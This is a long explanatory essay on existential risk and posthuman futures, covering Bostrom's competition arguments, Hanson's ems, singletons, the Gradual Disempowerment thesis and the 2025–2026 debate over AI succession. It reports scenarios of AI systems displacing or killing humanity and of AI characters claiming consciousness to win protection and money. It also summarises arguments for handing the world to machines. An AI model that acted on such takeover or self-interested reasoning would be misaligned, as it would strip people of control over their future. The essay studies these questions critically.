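Most uploads might not want to copy themselves, but if one in a million doubled its numbers every year while the rest stayed constant, the copiers would be a majority within about 20 years. A welfare programme that guaranteed every copy an income would soon go bankrupt. The copiers would also drive down wages, but a mind that lived on its own property could still live well for as long as it kept that property.

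### A smaller share or none

Suppose hobbyists own 99 per cent of all wealth and spend enough on enjoyment that their wealth grows by 1 per cent a year. Their competitors own the other 1 per cent and reinvest everything, so their wealth grows by 2 per cent a year. If nobody steals, the competitors have as much wealth as the hobbyists after about 466 years. After 1,000 years the hobbyists are roughly 21,000 times richer than they were at the start, but they own only about half a per cent of the total.

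Bostrom calls this a disaster even though the hobbyists have never been better off. If the competitors' lives have no value, more than 99 per cent of the available matter and energy has been wasted, when conscious beings could have used it well. On Greaves's definition, too, expecting such a loss could count as an existential catastrophe even if nobody was ever harmed. People who care mainly about how well existing individuals fare will be much less troubled.

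The hobbyists risk extinction if their property is insecure. The competitors might take their wealth in a coup, or more quietly by getting governments to pass laws that favour the competitors. Bostrom expects a net transfer of wealth from the hobbyists to the competitors because the competitors would be more productive. Even perfectly enforced property rights would protect only what somebody already owned, and nearly all of space is unclaimed.

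However, open war would not necessarily drive the hobbyists extinct. Unlike plants competing for the same soil, intelligent agents can form alliances. If future minds could bind themselves permanently and verifiably to an alliance, some hobbyists might join the winning side early on good terms and be safe from then on.

### Hanson's two futures

*Burning the Cosmic Commons* (Hanson, 1998) describes what a race for unclaimed space might look like. As Bostrom and Assadi recount it, colonists who use a star system's resources for anything except sending out more colonists gradually lose to those who do nothing else. Selection at the frontier would favour the fastest spreaders, who might consume most of the reachable universe and leave little for anyone who wanted to live in it.

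Hanson's later book *The Age of Em* (2016) describes an economy of uploads, or "ems", on Earth. *Gradual Disempowerment* summarises this economy as a hyper-productive world too fast for ordinary humans to compete in, where most of the population are short-lived copies of a few extremely productive people. This is close to the world of Bostrom's growth argument, but Hanson views it much more favourably. Ems would be whole human minds with human feelings, and employers would copy people who took satisfaction in their work, so an em's life could be worth living even near subsistence.

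The two writers differ less about economics than about which minds would outcompete the others. Hanson's world is possible if whole human minds remain the best workers, but if rented modules do the work better, ems would be only a stage on the way to the Mindless Outsourcers. Hanson's picture also leaves open how good a life of contented overwork is. According to Assadi, futurist writers disagree about this, and the idea of an "evolutionary future" does not settle it.

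### The singleton and its dangers

Bostrom thinks society could stop ruthless competitors from arising through copying errors, but not through new traits that emerge as minds learn, improve themselves or share modules, unless it banned nearly all experimentation. Preventing new traits would also not be enough, because some people alive now would happily give up leisure and make as many copies of themselves as they could.

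Society could instead change what competition rewards. Bostrom prefers taxing outsourcing to banning it, because outsourcing would often be useful. He would also subsidise what he calls "eudaemonic" agents, meaning conscious ones who still do things for their own sake. Less valuable agents could remain, and might benefit everyone by adding to total wealth.

Private funding from people who value such lives might not be enough to sustain them without a government's help. Bostrom gives two reasons for this besides the insecurity of property. The hobbyists' values could drift over time, with few other people coming to share them. Market spending on a future with flourishing minds would also probably be too low, as it is for preventing existential risk, because people who paid nothing would benefit too.

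One country could adopt the tax on its own, but it would become less productive than its rivals. Competition would then take place between countries instead of individuals, with the same result. A country that foresaw this might abandon the policy before any rival overtook it. Only a power with no competitors could remain inefficient permanently, so Bostrom concludes that only a singleton could control evolution in the long run. A singleton could be a democratic world government, a stable alliance, a superintelligent machine or perhaps a moral code so widely shared that it enforced itself. It could delay wide-ranging space settlement until it could ensure that the settlers, and whatever they built, would keep its basic laws.

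The same power could become a permanent tyranny. Bostrom acknowledges this and treats the question of what to promote now as separate. The economist Bryan Caplan, whom Assadi quotes, adds that a world dictatorship could let science and the economy stagnate without falling behind anyone. Hanson has raised the worry that a government without competitors would slowly decay.

So a singleton would replace one existential risk with another. Tyranny could begin as soon as the singleton did, whereas selection might take a very long time to erode what people value. That is a reason to delay creating a singleton, at least while minds cannot be copied and nobody is settling other stars. The case for delay would weaken once mind copying or interstellar settlement was close.

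### Competing first and enjoying later

In 2012, Carl Shulman, who later co-wrote *AGI and Lock-in*, challenged the claim that caring about value must be a handicap. He imagined two civilisations setting out to colonise the same region of space. The Eudaimonians want to fill it with happy lives, and the Locusts want only to spread. He argued that the Eudaimonians could copy the Locusts by spreading as fast as possible, then start creating happy lives once there was nothing left to claim. *The Grabby Values Selection Thesis* calls this the convergent preemptive colonization argument.

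An instruction to produce something worthwhile at the end would add very little to a self-copying probe, which must carry engines, factories and vast amounts of technical data anyway. If it slowed the probes by one part in a trillion, the Eudaimonians would fall a hundredth of a light year behind over a journey of 10 billion light years. At close to the speed of light, they would arrive less than four days late. The delay could not build up forever, because the expansion of the universe puts all but a finite number of galaxies out of reach.

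This is a strong reply to the fear that Locusts would win the race for space, because people with something to live for need not be slower. They would have to be patient, however, and agents whose values forbid certain methods would still be at a disadvantage. *The Grabby Values Selection Thesis* gives the example of agents who object to causing "space pollution".

The reply works less well in an upload economy. A probe can carry its purpose as fixed instructions, but a worker who has to keep adapting to the market may have different purposes by the time the work is over. There would also be no time for enjoyment if the competition never ended. And an agent that had outsourced its consciousness could not enjoy anything unless it had left orders for someone to rebuild it.

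### Whether anyone chooses the future

Assadi defines an evolutionary future as one in which competition takes the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen. The main historical example is farming. Early farmers were more malnourished and diseased than hunter-gatherers, but a given area of land could support more of them, so farmers tended to win fights over territory. Over thousands of years, hunter-gatherers died, moved away or took up farming themselves, and people had no way to decide together whether this should happen.

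Competition does not seem to be eliminating inefficient customs at present. Assadi observes that many countries restrict nuclear power more tightly than fossil fuels, although nuclear power is generally safer and would probably make them more competitive. But technology now changes so fast that competition has little time to eliminate such customs before conditions change again. If invention eventually slowed, competitive pressure could return.

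Assadi identifies three things that could prevent an evolutionary future, including Bostrom's world government and strong coordination among independent powers. For example, in the 1970s, the fishers of Alanya in Turkey prevented overfishing by drawing lots for numbered fishing spots and moving to the next spot each day, and they enforced the system themselves. Machines that enforced treaties could help future rivals coordinate only if each trusted the other's engineering. The winning entry in a 2015 programming contest about nuclear disarmament was innocent-looking software that would have let a country pass off fake warheads as real ones.

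The remaining possibility is that defence has a strong advantage, so a society could ignore its competitors without being conquered. Some hunter-gatherers of the Andaman Islands kept their way of life for thousands of years because farmers could not cross the sea to reach them. The distances between stars might protect future societies in the same way.

If nothing but these three conditions could prevent an evolutionary future, its probability is at least the probability that all three are absent:

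*P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination) × P(no defensive advantage)*

Each factor assumes that the conditions before it have failed, and the whole calculation assumes that humanity avoids extinction and an AI takeover. If every factor is one half, the bound is 12.5 per cent. For equal factors to bring it below 1 per cent, each safeguard would need at least a 78 per cent chance of working. These illustrative figures support Assadi's point that dismissing the danger requires considerable confidence about politics and technology, but they don't show that the future would be bad. Assadi calls the bad version "value erosion", a term from the political scientist Allan Dafoe, and warns that it may be very hard to prevent. People who give competition a larger role in driving history should expect less from a deliberate plan to stop it.

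### Gradual disempowerment

Bostrom's scenarios begin with uploads. *Gradual Disempowerment*, a 2025 paper by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, applies similar reasoning to present institutions and to AI systems that keep improving. The argument does not depend on a sudden leap in capability or a plot by AI systems.

The paper's central observation is that economies, cultures and states serve people for two reasons. The first is that people steer them deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. The second is that they depend on human work and thought, which forces them to keep people reasonably healthy, educated and willing. This dependence is easy to overlook because every society so far has had it. If AI did the work better and more cheaply, the dependence would end, and deliberate control would also weaken because, for example, a strike achieves nothing when the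 employer does not need the strikers.

Consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of US output, and pay for labour has long been about 60 per cent. Firms produce what people want largely because people earn wages to spend. A company that kept humans in charge of its decisions might lose to one that let AI systems make them, so even reluctant managers would have to follow. If labour's share fell from 60 per cent to 6 while the economy grew tenfold, total wages would stay the same, but workers would command a tenth of their former share of production. The paper calls this relative disempowerment. It becomes absolute if AI-run businesses bid up the price of land and energy until people cannot afford necessities. Relative and absolute disempowerment correspond to Bostrom's two ways of losing to a competitor, applied to humanity as a whole.

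Ideas have also depended on people. A belief that ruined everyone who held it tended to disappear along with them, which set a rough limit on how harmful a culture could become. AI systems that create and pass on ideas could remove that limit. As an early example, which did little actual harm, the paper cites "Sydney", a volatile personality that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users spread its conversations online, the conversations entered the training data of later models, and other companies' systems could soon imitate Sydney after a few lines of prompting.

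Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. The paper argues that this need pushed states to educate their people and extend political rights, and that it helped turn South Korea and Taiwan into democracies. A state funded by taxes on AI companies and policed by machines would have less reason to listen to its citizens. The nearest existing comparison is the "rentier state", which gets most of its income from oil or similar sources.

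The comparison is useful but easy to overstate. *Position (2026)*, a paper that argues for a tax on AI use, lists Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman as rentier states and claims that most of their citizens live in abject poverty. This is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, where most citizens are fairly comfortable but have little say in government. Those two countries are better evidence of relative disempowerment than of absolute disempowerment. Their governments also still need people to run them, so neither country can show what would happen if governments no longer did.

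*Gradual Disempowerment* argues that a correction in one part of society can add to the strain in another, which weakens the hope that the state would correct the economy or that public opinion would correct the state. If governments taxed AI profits and gave everyone an income, people would no longer depend on employers, but they would depend entirely on a government that no longer depended on them. This is a problem for the tax proposal, whose supporters want governments to act before they lose the incentive to do so. As evidence that owning the AI companies might not preserve people's influence either, the paper cites the English landed aristocracy, who owned much of the country's wealth at the start of the industrial revolution and still lost power to entrepreneurs. However, they lost it slowly, and many stayed rich.

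### Replies and recent evidence

The most detailed criticism comes from sociology. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that *Gradual Disempowerment* includes only the feedback that makes matters worse. People also notice what is happening to them, argue about what it means and organise. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. In 2023 the Writers Guild of America went on strike, partly to win rules on the use of AI. The workers now at risk are often highly skilled and so may be better at organising. Jedlička also expects the United States, the European Union and China to follow different paths, which would make a global and permanent loss of influence less likely.

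This is a fair correction to accounts in which people simply watch, but it is less reassuring about the outcome. The machine-breakers lost even though the government still needed human soldiers to put them down, and Jedlička more or less concedes their defeat by calling their direct effect short-lived. Differences between countries help only if a cautious country can prosper beside a reckless one, but *Gradual Disempowerment* warns that the strongest economies might be those where people had the least power, which is also the tenth step of Bostrom's argument. Jedlička doesn't promise a peaceful outcome either. The paper's "social singularity" is a sudden upheaval that people cause because they expect advanced AI, possibly before it arrives.

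Other recent work mostly fills in parts of the mechanism:

- *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks (2025)* draws the economic route as a flowchart, from capable AI through widespread use and lost jobs to people who cannot afford to live. The last link holds only if nobody redistributes the gains.
- *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance (2026)* describes governments that keep rushing to visible emergencies while the slow loss goes unattended. Elections continue, but representatives merely approve what algorithms recommend.
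- *Memetic Capture (2026)* puts culture first, because people form there the values with which they govern everything else. It treats the political effects of social media as proof that this has begun, but supports that large claim with a single work from 2014.
- *Who's in Charge? (2026)*, a study of how people use language models, suggests that workers will face competition from teams of humans and AI before they face AI alone. If the teams' output reflected human values less faithfully but cost less, important work could drift away from those values while people were still doing it.

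None of these measures a society-wide loss of human influence. *Gradual Disempowerment* proposes measures that could, such as AI's share of national output, the proportion of major company decisions that AI systems make, and the complexity of new laws. Sienicki and Sienicki suggest a scale of human agency from 0 to 1, but caution that a low score would not show whether people could recover. It would also not show how influence was divided among them. Wages may be a particularly poor warning because, in a simplified model in *Gradual Disempowerment*, they rise early in automation and then collapse before it is complete.

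The paper's remedies include requiring human oversight of important decisions, taxing AI revenue to support human participation, and giving people AI delegates to argue for their interests. The paper treats limits on AI influence mainly as stopgaps, because the more burdensome they are, the more companies and countries will gain by evading them. It says that "no one has a concrete plausible plan" for stopping the process.

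Some people in the AI industry expect humans to give up control on purpose. Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, reports a conversation with someone at a large AI company who saw no alternative to rule by a benevolent machine, but thought it much better than extinction. Teslo found this attitude common in San Francisco, though this impression comes from three weeks of conversations as a newcomer. Teslo objects that it is hard to see what democracy would mean in such a world, or when most of humanity would have agreed to it. Yet Bostrom's singleton could take the form of a friendly superintelligence. It might end the competition that threatens to strip the future of value, but it would do so by making human disempowerment permanent.

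## Whether staying human or being replaced would be a catastrophe

Nearly everyone would call a permanent tyranny a terrible loss, but people agree much less about two other futures. In one, people live happily for as long as nature allows but never become posthuman. In the other, posthumans or machines flourish after the last human has died. On Bostrom's definitions, the first can be an existential catastrophe and the second a success, though many people would reverse those judgments.

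Staying human would be a catastrophe only if posthuman lives would be so much better than human ones, or so much more numerous, that a future without them would have only a small fraction of the value humanity could otherwise expect. It would not be enough for some posthuman lives to be better. Anyone who cares mainly about particular people will also ask whether becoming posthuman would be good for those people.

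### Bostrom's case for posthuman lives

Bostrom (2008) gives the fullest defence of posthuman life in *Why I Want to be a Posthuman When I Grow Up*. He defines a posthuman as a being with at least one general capacity far beyond what any present human could reach without new technology. He considers three such capacities: staying healthy and active, thinking (including appreciating music and humour), and feeling (including enjoying life and responding fittingly to other people). He claims that some possible posthuman lives would be very good, and that most people now alive could benefit from becoming posthuman in some way. He accepts that other posthuman lives would be wretched, and sets aside questions of cost, safety and social effects.

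Bostrom mainly argues that the people best placed to judge a capacity are those who have it. In one survey, only 27 per cent of respondents wanted to live to 100 or beyond, yet 64 per cent of them later said that reaching that age would be worth a strict diet, regular exercise and giving up alcohol. He concludes that what people say about their ideal lifespan is a poor guide to what they would choose. Old people know more about old age, and they mostly want to go on living. Among 414 hospital patients aged 80 to 98, about 41 per cent would not have given up any time alive in exchange for excellent health, and another 28 per cent would have given up at most one month in twelve.

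Bostrom argues similarly about thinking. Gifted musicians seem at least as keen to improve as people with no ear for music, and he guesses that this would still be true in lifelong solitary confinement, where improvement could bring neither money nor fame. It would be odd if every gain up to the present human maximum were worth having but the next were worthless. But he admits that the evidence is anecdotal, and that some people may have become good musicians because they cared unusually strongly about music. The people making these judgments also have experience only of the human range, so they can say whether life at 90 is worth living but not whether life at 900 would be.

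Bostrom also argues from the number of untried lives. He imagines a tribe that has always lived in a narrow valley. A sage climbs the ridge, sees plains, forests and the sea, and suggests that so much land probably holds great riches. Similarly, the range of lives open to posthumans is far larger than the human range, so it would be surprising if humans already had all the best ones. This is a good reason to explore. But a larger range also includes more bad lives, and its size does not show how much better off humans would be if they became posthuman.

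Even if a posthuman life is good, becoming posthuman might be bad for the person who changes. Joseph Haydn may have had a better life than Joe Bloggs, an ordinary man, but turning Bloggs into Haydn would wipe out Bloggs's memories, goals and personality, and so presumably end his existence. Bostrom replies that someone could become posthuman gradually and by choice, keeping old memories and relationships while gaining new abilities. Growing up changes a child at least as much, and nobody considers that a misfortune. He allows for exceptions, for example if Bloggs's deepest commitment is to a wife who wants him to stay human, in which case becoming posthuman might be bad for him overall.

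The comparison with childhood is persuasive about identity but less persuasive about value, because adults can say from experience that adulthood is good, while there are no posthumans yet who could say this about being posthuman.

### Human nature as a reason to stay human

In *Humanity's End* (2010), the philosopher Nicholas Agar rejects radical enhancement, which would take people far beyond human limits. He argues that the value of an experience is relative to a species, so that something worth a great deal to a human might be worth little to a posthuman, and that humans therefore have a strong reason to remain human. He does accept some enhancement. His earlier book *Liberal Eugenics* defended parents who use technology to enhance their children, as long as the changes enrich the children's plans for life instead of constraining them, as Bronstein (2010) explains in *Book review*.

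Bostrom's essay discusses a similar objection, that a clover would not benefit from becoming a rhododendron because a thriving clover thrives as much as a thriving rhododendron. He answers that people, unlike plants, have interests that depend on what they care about, or would care about if they knew more. A farmer has reason to tend her crops while she farms, but this doesn't give her a reason to remain a farmer.

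This reply succeeds against the idea that humans have a fixed function. It is weaker if the goods in question are things people already care about for their own sake, such as raising a family. Someone who foresees that enhancement would make her indifferent to her children has a reason to refuse it now, even if she would be content afterwards. The strength of that reason depends on the person, so it cannot show that everyone should stay human. But Agar's view does raise a difficulty for anyone who says that staying human forever would be a catastrophe. If human and posthuman goods have no common measure, nobody can say that a human future would contain only a hundredth of the value of a posthuman one.

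Agar also warns that the most drastic ways of enhancing the mind could kill us, that greatly extended lives might lack some valuable experiences, and that posthumans might tyrannise ordinary humans. Death and tyranny are dangers of the transition, so someone could take both seriously and still think a safe route to posthumanity would be worth having.

The political scientist Francis Fukuyama is mainly concerned with equality. In *Our Posthuman Future* (2002), he argues that equal rights depend on a human nature that everyone shares, whatever their talent, sex or colour. If some people altered that nature, the basis for treating everyone as equals might disappear. Fukuyama later called transhumanism the world's most dangerous idea. Sorgner's chapter *Is Transhumanism the Most Dangerous Idea in the World?* takes its title from this charge. Fukuyama also thinks that our better and worse traits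 depend on one another, so a person incapable of jealousy might also be incapable of love.

Bostrom responds that human nature includes much that is "thoroughly unrespectable", so a trait is not worth keeping just because it is natural. *In Defense of Posthuman Dignity* (Bostrom, 2005) argues that posthumans could have dignity too. Existing democracies give equal votes to people of very unequal ability, which suggests that equal rights can survive some differences in capacity. Whether they would survive a difference as large as that between humans and posthumans is unknown. Fukuyama's worry is therefore a good argument against enhancing only part of the population, but it applies less to a world where everyone who wanted enhancement could have it.

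### The test of a common-sense utopia

None of this shows whether a permanently human future would be a catastrophe. Bostrom argues in his essay that posthuman lives could be better than ours, but does not estimate how much better. *Beyond Existential Risk* (MacAskill and Assadi, 2026) describes a "common-sense utopia" that is a useful test case. In it, a hundred billion people are alive at any time, all of them wonderfully happy. They are free to do almost anything that does not harm others, and can choose among many cultures. Bargaining has replaced war, nature has recovered, and animals suffer very little. The description leaves open whether these people are enhanced. This section assumes that they are not, and that none of their descendants ever will be.

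MacAskill and Assadi report an intuition about this world. No future seems so good that it would be worth giving up a guarantee of the utopia for a 99.9 per cent risk of painless extinction and a 0.1 per cent chance of that better future. Let *U* be the value of the utopia, *B* the value of the best possible future, and extinction zero. Someone who goes by expected value and refuses a gamble with a risk *r* of extinction must think that

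*U > (1 − r) × B*

Refusing the gamble at a 99.9 per cent risk of extinction therefore implies only that the utopia is worth more than a thousandth of the best future, which does not settle whether accepting the utopia would be an existential catastrophe. Suppose the best future was otherwise certain. On Greaves's definition, settling for the utopia would then be such a catastrophe if the utopia were worth less than a tenth of the best future, at her threshold of 90 per cent, or less than half, at a threshold of 50 per cent. To deny that it would be a catastrophe, a person would have to refuse the gamble even at a 90 per cent risk of extinction under the first threshold, or a 50 per cent risk under the second.

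Most people would probably refuse to toss a coin that could either make an already wonderful world better or kill everyone in it. But they might refuse out of caution, or out of horror at killing everyone alive, and neither is a measure of how good the two futures are.

Total utilitarians get a very different answer. MacAskill and Assadi estimate that humanity could reach roughly 10²² star systems. If each could support one such utopia, a single utopia would realise only one part in 10²² of the possible value, and settling for it would be a catastrophe by an enormous margin. But the loss comes mostly from having fewer people, so ordinary humans living happily around many stars could make up most of it without any change to their minds or bodies. They would still count as posthuman on Bostrom's 2009 list once there were more than a trillion of them. With the population held fixed, staying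 human would be a catastrophe only if each posthuman life were at least twice as good as a wonderfully happy human life, or ten times as good on the stricter threshold.

Nobody knows whether posthuman life could be ten times as good as the best human life. MacAskill and Assadi suggest comparing ten years as good as the best experiences of your life with three days of the best experience possible, followed by almost ten years of neutral existence. Ten years is about 1,200 times as long as three days, so preferring the three days would imply that the best possible experience is more than about 1,200 times as good as the best you have known. Their intuition is that the ten good years are better, or that the answer is unclear, but the best possible experience could still be ten times as good as the best you have known. They also give a reason to think humans are poor judges of how good life could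 be. An animal can lose all its chances of reproducing within minutes but can hardly ever gain as much in so short a time, so evolution would have favored making terrible pain easier to produce than great joy. Minds with a different history might feel joy as intense as the worst human agony.

In *Democratising Risk*, Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp object to measuring the future this way. They point out that it would put a society that lasted a billion years, sustainably and fairly but without major technological progress, in the same category as extinction in a nuclear war. They expect few people to agree with that classification. In a 2007 survey of the World Transhumanist Association, 90 per cent of the members who responded were male, and their median age was in the early thirties. In another survey, fewer than a quarter of philosophers accepted consequentialism, the family of theories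 that includes utilitarianism. Cremer and Kemp grant that an unpopular view may be true, but they object that a small group's ideal is shaping decisions about which risks everyone should run.

Bostrom never says that the two outcomes are equally bad, and putting them in one category does not imply it. But the category is supposed to identify what humanity has most reason to prevent, so including the billion good years gives a contested ideal the same urgency as survival. Cremer and Kemp propose studying catastrophes separately from "extinction ethics", the study of what is good or bad about extinction, and "existential ethics", the study of what is good or bad about different forms of society. This separation would be easy enough for volcanoes and pandemics but harder for lock-in, because researchers have to decide which permanent arrangements are dangerous before studying how to prevent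 them.

Much also depends on whether people could still change their minds. In 2002, Bostrom illustrated the permanent loss of posthumanity with an imagined religious or ecological movement that used surveillance or mind control to stop progress, and he cited Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*. People in such a world would have lost their freedom as well as their posthuman future. If each generation instead chose to stay human and left the next one free to decide differently, humanity would keep the option of becoming posthuman, and with it most of what people usually mean by potential. Under the expected-value definition, however, a society that was almost certain never to use that freedom would have lost nearly as much expected value as a society without it.

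The argument that a permanently human future would be a catastrophe is therefore strongest for people who add up wellbeing across all possible lives, and they care mainly about how many lives there are. The claim that human minds and bodies are themselves limiting enough to make such a future a catastrophe remains a conjecture.

### The inclusive view of humanity

For most writers on existential risk, whether replacement by posthumans or machines would be a disaster depends on what the successors are like. Ord uses "humanity" to include any new moral agents that humans create. In his view, humans matter to the future partly because they are the only beings known to respond to moral reasons, and a successor could do that too. Greaves distinguishes a partial standpoint, which gives special weight to humans, from an impartial one, which does not. She defines extinction from the impartial standpoint,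 so replacement by intelligent, sentient successors, whether enhanced humans or machines, does not count as extinction.

Greaves then describes a stranger case, in which machines that feel nothing take over the world and humanity dies out, but the machines go on to create large numbers of beings who live very well. She says this need not be an existential catastrophe either. For a time there might be nobody on Earth with a life worth living, but the long future would be full of such lives. On this view, it fundamentally matters that many beings flourish over the long future, whoever rules them and however they came to exist. The example relies on the machines continuing to produce happy lives for a very long time, although they feel no happiness themselves.

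The obvious objection to the inclusive view is that it permits the end of our species. Its defenders agree that it does, under the right conditions, but point out that a rule against our species ending would also forbid harmless evolution. The strength of this reply depends on how the species ends.

### Ways for a species to end

In *Human Extinction* (2023), the philosopher Émile P. Torres distinguishes several meanings of "extinction." Terminal extinction means that our species disappears for good, and final extinction means that it does so without leaving any successors. Phyletic extinction occurs when our species evolves into another one, and normative extinction occurs when our descendants lose something essential to being human. If machines replaced us and flourished, humanity's extinction would be terminal but not final, and on the inclusive view it would not be a catastrophe.

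Torres also distinguishes the process of going extinct from the state of being extinct. The same state could come about in very different ways:

- **Gradual descent:** over ten thousand years, parents make small genetic changes to their children, until the newest generation could no longer have children with people like us.
- **Voluntary handover:** after a long debate, people decide to have no more children and leave the world to conscious machines that they admire. The last humans die of old age.
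- **Violent displacement:** machines kill everyone because they want the land and energy that people use.

Suppose that all three cases eventually produce 10²⁰ successors, who live equally well in each. The violent route then differs from the other two in that 8 billion people are killed. Even if each death counts as much as a successor's whole life, the deaths amount to less than a ten-billionth of the total value, so the massacre would not be an existential catastrophe under Greaves's inequality. It would still be the worst crime in history, and any moral theory that includes rights would forbid it. A concept designed to measure the value of the whole future can therefore leave out most of what people fear about being replaced.

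A voluntary handover is difficult because some people would probably refuse. If only one person in a thousand did, that would be 8 million people. Ending the species would mean overriding their decision, but they could remain human if successors lived alongside them.

Torres (2026), in *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading*, doubts that living alongside posthumans is a real option. Torres distinguishes the "coexistence view", which favors creating a posthuman species without replacing humanity, from the "replacement view", which favors doing both. Torres thinks coexistence would soon turn into replacement, because humans would be useless to posthumans and would consume resources that posthumans could use for other purposes.

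The prediction that posthumans would replace humans is plausible if the two have to share one crowded planet, or if every act of generosity puts posthumans at a competitive disadvantage. It is less plausible for a civilisation spread across many stars, since it would give up almost nothing by sparing the Earth. Someone who doubts the prediction can want posthumans to exist without wanting humans to disappear.

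### The succession debate of 2025 and 2026

For a long time, few people argued openly that machines should replace humanity. The roboticist Hans Moravec, who described future machines as our "mind children", was an early exception. In June 2025 Daniel Faggella, an AI market researcher, held a symposium in San Francisco called "Worthy Successor: AI and the Future After Humankind" (Torres, 2025, *Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity*). Faggella uses "worthy successor" to mean a posthuman intelligence so capable and so morally valuable that we should be glad for it to determine the future in our place.

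People who hold such views argue, roughly, that the world matters because of some property, such as consciousness or creativity, and that machines could have far more of it than humans. They see preferring humans regardless as a prejudice like racism, based on the material of the brain instead of the colour of the skin. Richard Sutton, a leading AI researcher, compares AI to children, whom parents guide and then allow to "grow into their own beings".

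The weakest step in the argument for AI succession is the move from what machines could be to what they will be. Jan Kulveit, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, argues in *The Memetics of AI Successionism* (2025) that defenders of succession often make the case that some form of it might one day be desirable, which is hard to deny, and then proceed as if they had shown that the forms likely to happen soon would be good. Kulveit thinks humans could become much wiser, both individually and collectively. Deciding to hand over the world after that would be very different from losing control to competitive pressure.

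Most of Kulveit's essay is about why the idea spreads, whether or not it is true. People who build advanced AI often know the arguments that it could be disastrous, yet they want to think of themselves as good. They may also grieve at the thought of becoming obsolete, and fear extinction or ending up on the losing side of history. Believing that our replacement would be a noble achievement relieves all these tensions. Kulveit expects people to assemble this belief from existing ideas, including contempt for human failings, concern for the rights of other beings, and faith in progress.

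The account is plausible, but Kulveit offers no measurements to support it. A critic commented on the essay that someone could write much the same about the AI safety movement, and that it is bad practice to explain opponents' psychology before answering their arguments. Kulveit accepted that several different examples would have been better than one. Explaining why people hold a belief gives anyone who finds the belief comforting a reason to examine it more carefully, but does not show that it is false.

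It is also unclear how many people hold this view. Torres says that replacement by independent AI has become "wildly popular" in Silicon Valley, and quotes the computer scientist Jaron Lanier as saying he meets many AI workers who think it would be good to wipe people out. These reports of conversations show that some people hold the view, but not how many.

In October 2026 Torres argued that the word "successionism" had become misleading because journalists used it only for the belief that independently created AI should inherit the world. Many people in the industry reject that belief but hope to become posthuman by merging with machines or uploading their minds. Torres considers the two camps rivals within one "pro-extinctionist" movement, because both would put a new kind of being in charge and, Torres believes, leave our species to die out.

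The wider category is useful because a world of uploads might contain no more living humans than a world of robots. Torres's argument against uploading makes the two futures look even more alike. If a technician made two uploads of you and sent them to different countries, you could not be in both places, so Torres concludes that neither would be you. Uploading would then create a new person and perhaps kill the old one. But the example shows only that you cannot be both copies, so a single upload might still be you. The philosopher Derek Parfit would add that survival matters because of psychological continuity, which an upload might have whether or not it is strictly the same person.

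The label "pro-extinctionist" is harder to defend. Torres applies it to people such as Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, while acknowledging that Amodei would probably never say in public that our species should die out. The label depends on Torres's prediction that coexistence would fail, and people who don't accept that prediction don't necessarily favour extinction.

### Partiality towards humans

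Some opponents of succession dispute the comparison with racism. They say that people may favour their own kind without proving it superior, just as parents may save their own child without showing that the child is better than the neighbours'. The philosopher Bernard Williams defended this view in his essay "The Human Prejudice". He imagined wise and benevolent aliens who conclude that the universe would go better without us. Williams thought it would be fair to ask a human who agreed with the aliens whose side they were on.

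Partiality towards humanity gives humans a reason to resist being replaced by machines, even if a world of flourishing machines would be better than a human one. Machines partial to their own kind would have an equally good reason to favour themselves, so the argument cannot settle who should prevail in a conflict. Nor would loyalty to humanity justify mistreating conscious machines, just as loyalty to a family does not entitle anyone to enslave strangers.

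It is also uncertain how far such loyalty extends into the future. People living ten thousand years from now may have a language, religion and morality that we would find as foreign as any machine's. Someone who feels attached to them because of common descent must explain why descent matters so much, and someone who cares about shared memories and ideals might find more of both in a machine that had learned from human culture. Kulveit appeals to a more immediate concern, which is that most people want their own children to inherit the world. A small group that replaced humanity would have to use force or deception to overcome that wish.

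### Uncertainty about machine consciousness

On the inclusive view, whether being replaced would be a catastrophe depends on what, if anything, our successors experience, and nobody can yet check that. A civilisation of happy machines might be among the best possible futures, but one whose members experience nothing, like Bostrom's Mindless Outsourcers, might look the same from outside.

Suppose that a future under human control is worth 100, and that a machine civilisation would be worth 150 if its members were conscious and happy but nothing if they were not. If the chance that they are conscious is 60 per cent, replacing humanity now has an expected value of 90, which is worse than keeping the human future. If the chance is 80 per cent, the expected value is 120, which is better. But in either case it would be better still to find out first and then choose. Waiting is worth

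*0.6 × 150 + 0.4 × 100 = 130*

with the lower probability, and 140 with the higher one. A human society that learns its machines are conscious can still hand over the world, whereas unconscious machines that have replaced humanity cannot bring it back unless somebody gave them the means and a reason to do so.

This calculation assumes that waiting has no downside, that people will eventually learn the answer, and that they will still be able to choose when they do. Each assumption could be false. If today's machines or their near successors are already conscious, people who keep control while they investigate may be causing suffering on a large scale. Consciousness would not be enough to make a succession good, because conscious machines could be miserable, and a civilisation of miserable minds would be worse than one with no conscious minds.

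An AI system's own report of whether it is conscious is weak evidence either way, at least while people reward or train it for giving a particular answer. Kulveit observes that AI characters that claim to be conscious can get protection and money from the people who talk to them, so such characters tend to spread. Companies, meanwhile, have often instructed their systems to deny that they are conscious.

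## How likely the transition is to fail

People who disagree about which futures would be failures will also disagree about how likely failure is. Even with an agreed definition, the probability is hard to estimate because nobody has ever observed a society becoming posthuman. In 2002 Bostrom distinguished two ways of estimating it. The direct way is to list specific dangers, give each a probability and add them up. The indirect way is to reason from general facts about humanity's position, such as how long it has survived and the absence of any sign of aliens.

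### Adding up specific dangers

Bostrom describes the direct method as subtracting the sum of the disaster probabilities from one. This is exact only if at most one of the disasters can happen, or if each figure means the chance that this disaster comes first. Suppose three independent dangers have chances of 10, 10 and 20 per cent. They add up to 40 per cent, but the chance that at least one of them strikes is

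*1 − 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.352*

That error is small compared with the uncertainty in the figures themselves. Estimating them would require knowing, for example, how much harder it is to build a defence against self-copying nanomachines than to build the machines, and whether superintelligence will arrive before nanotechnology.

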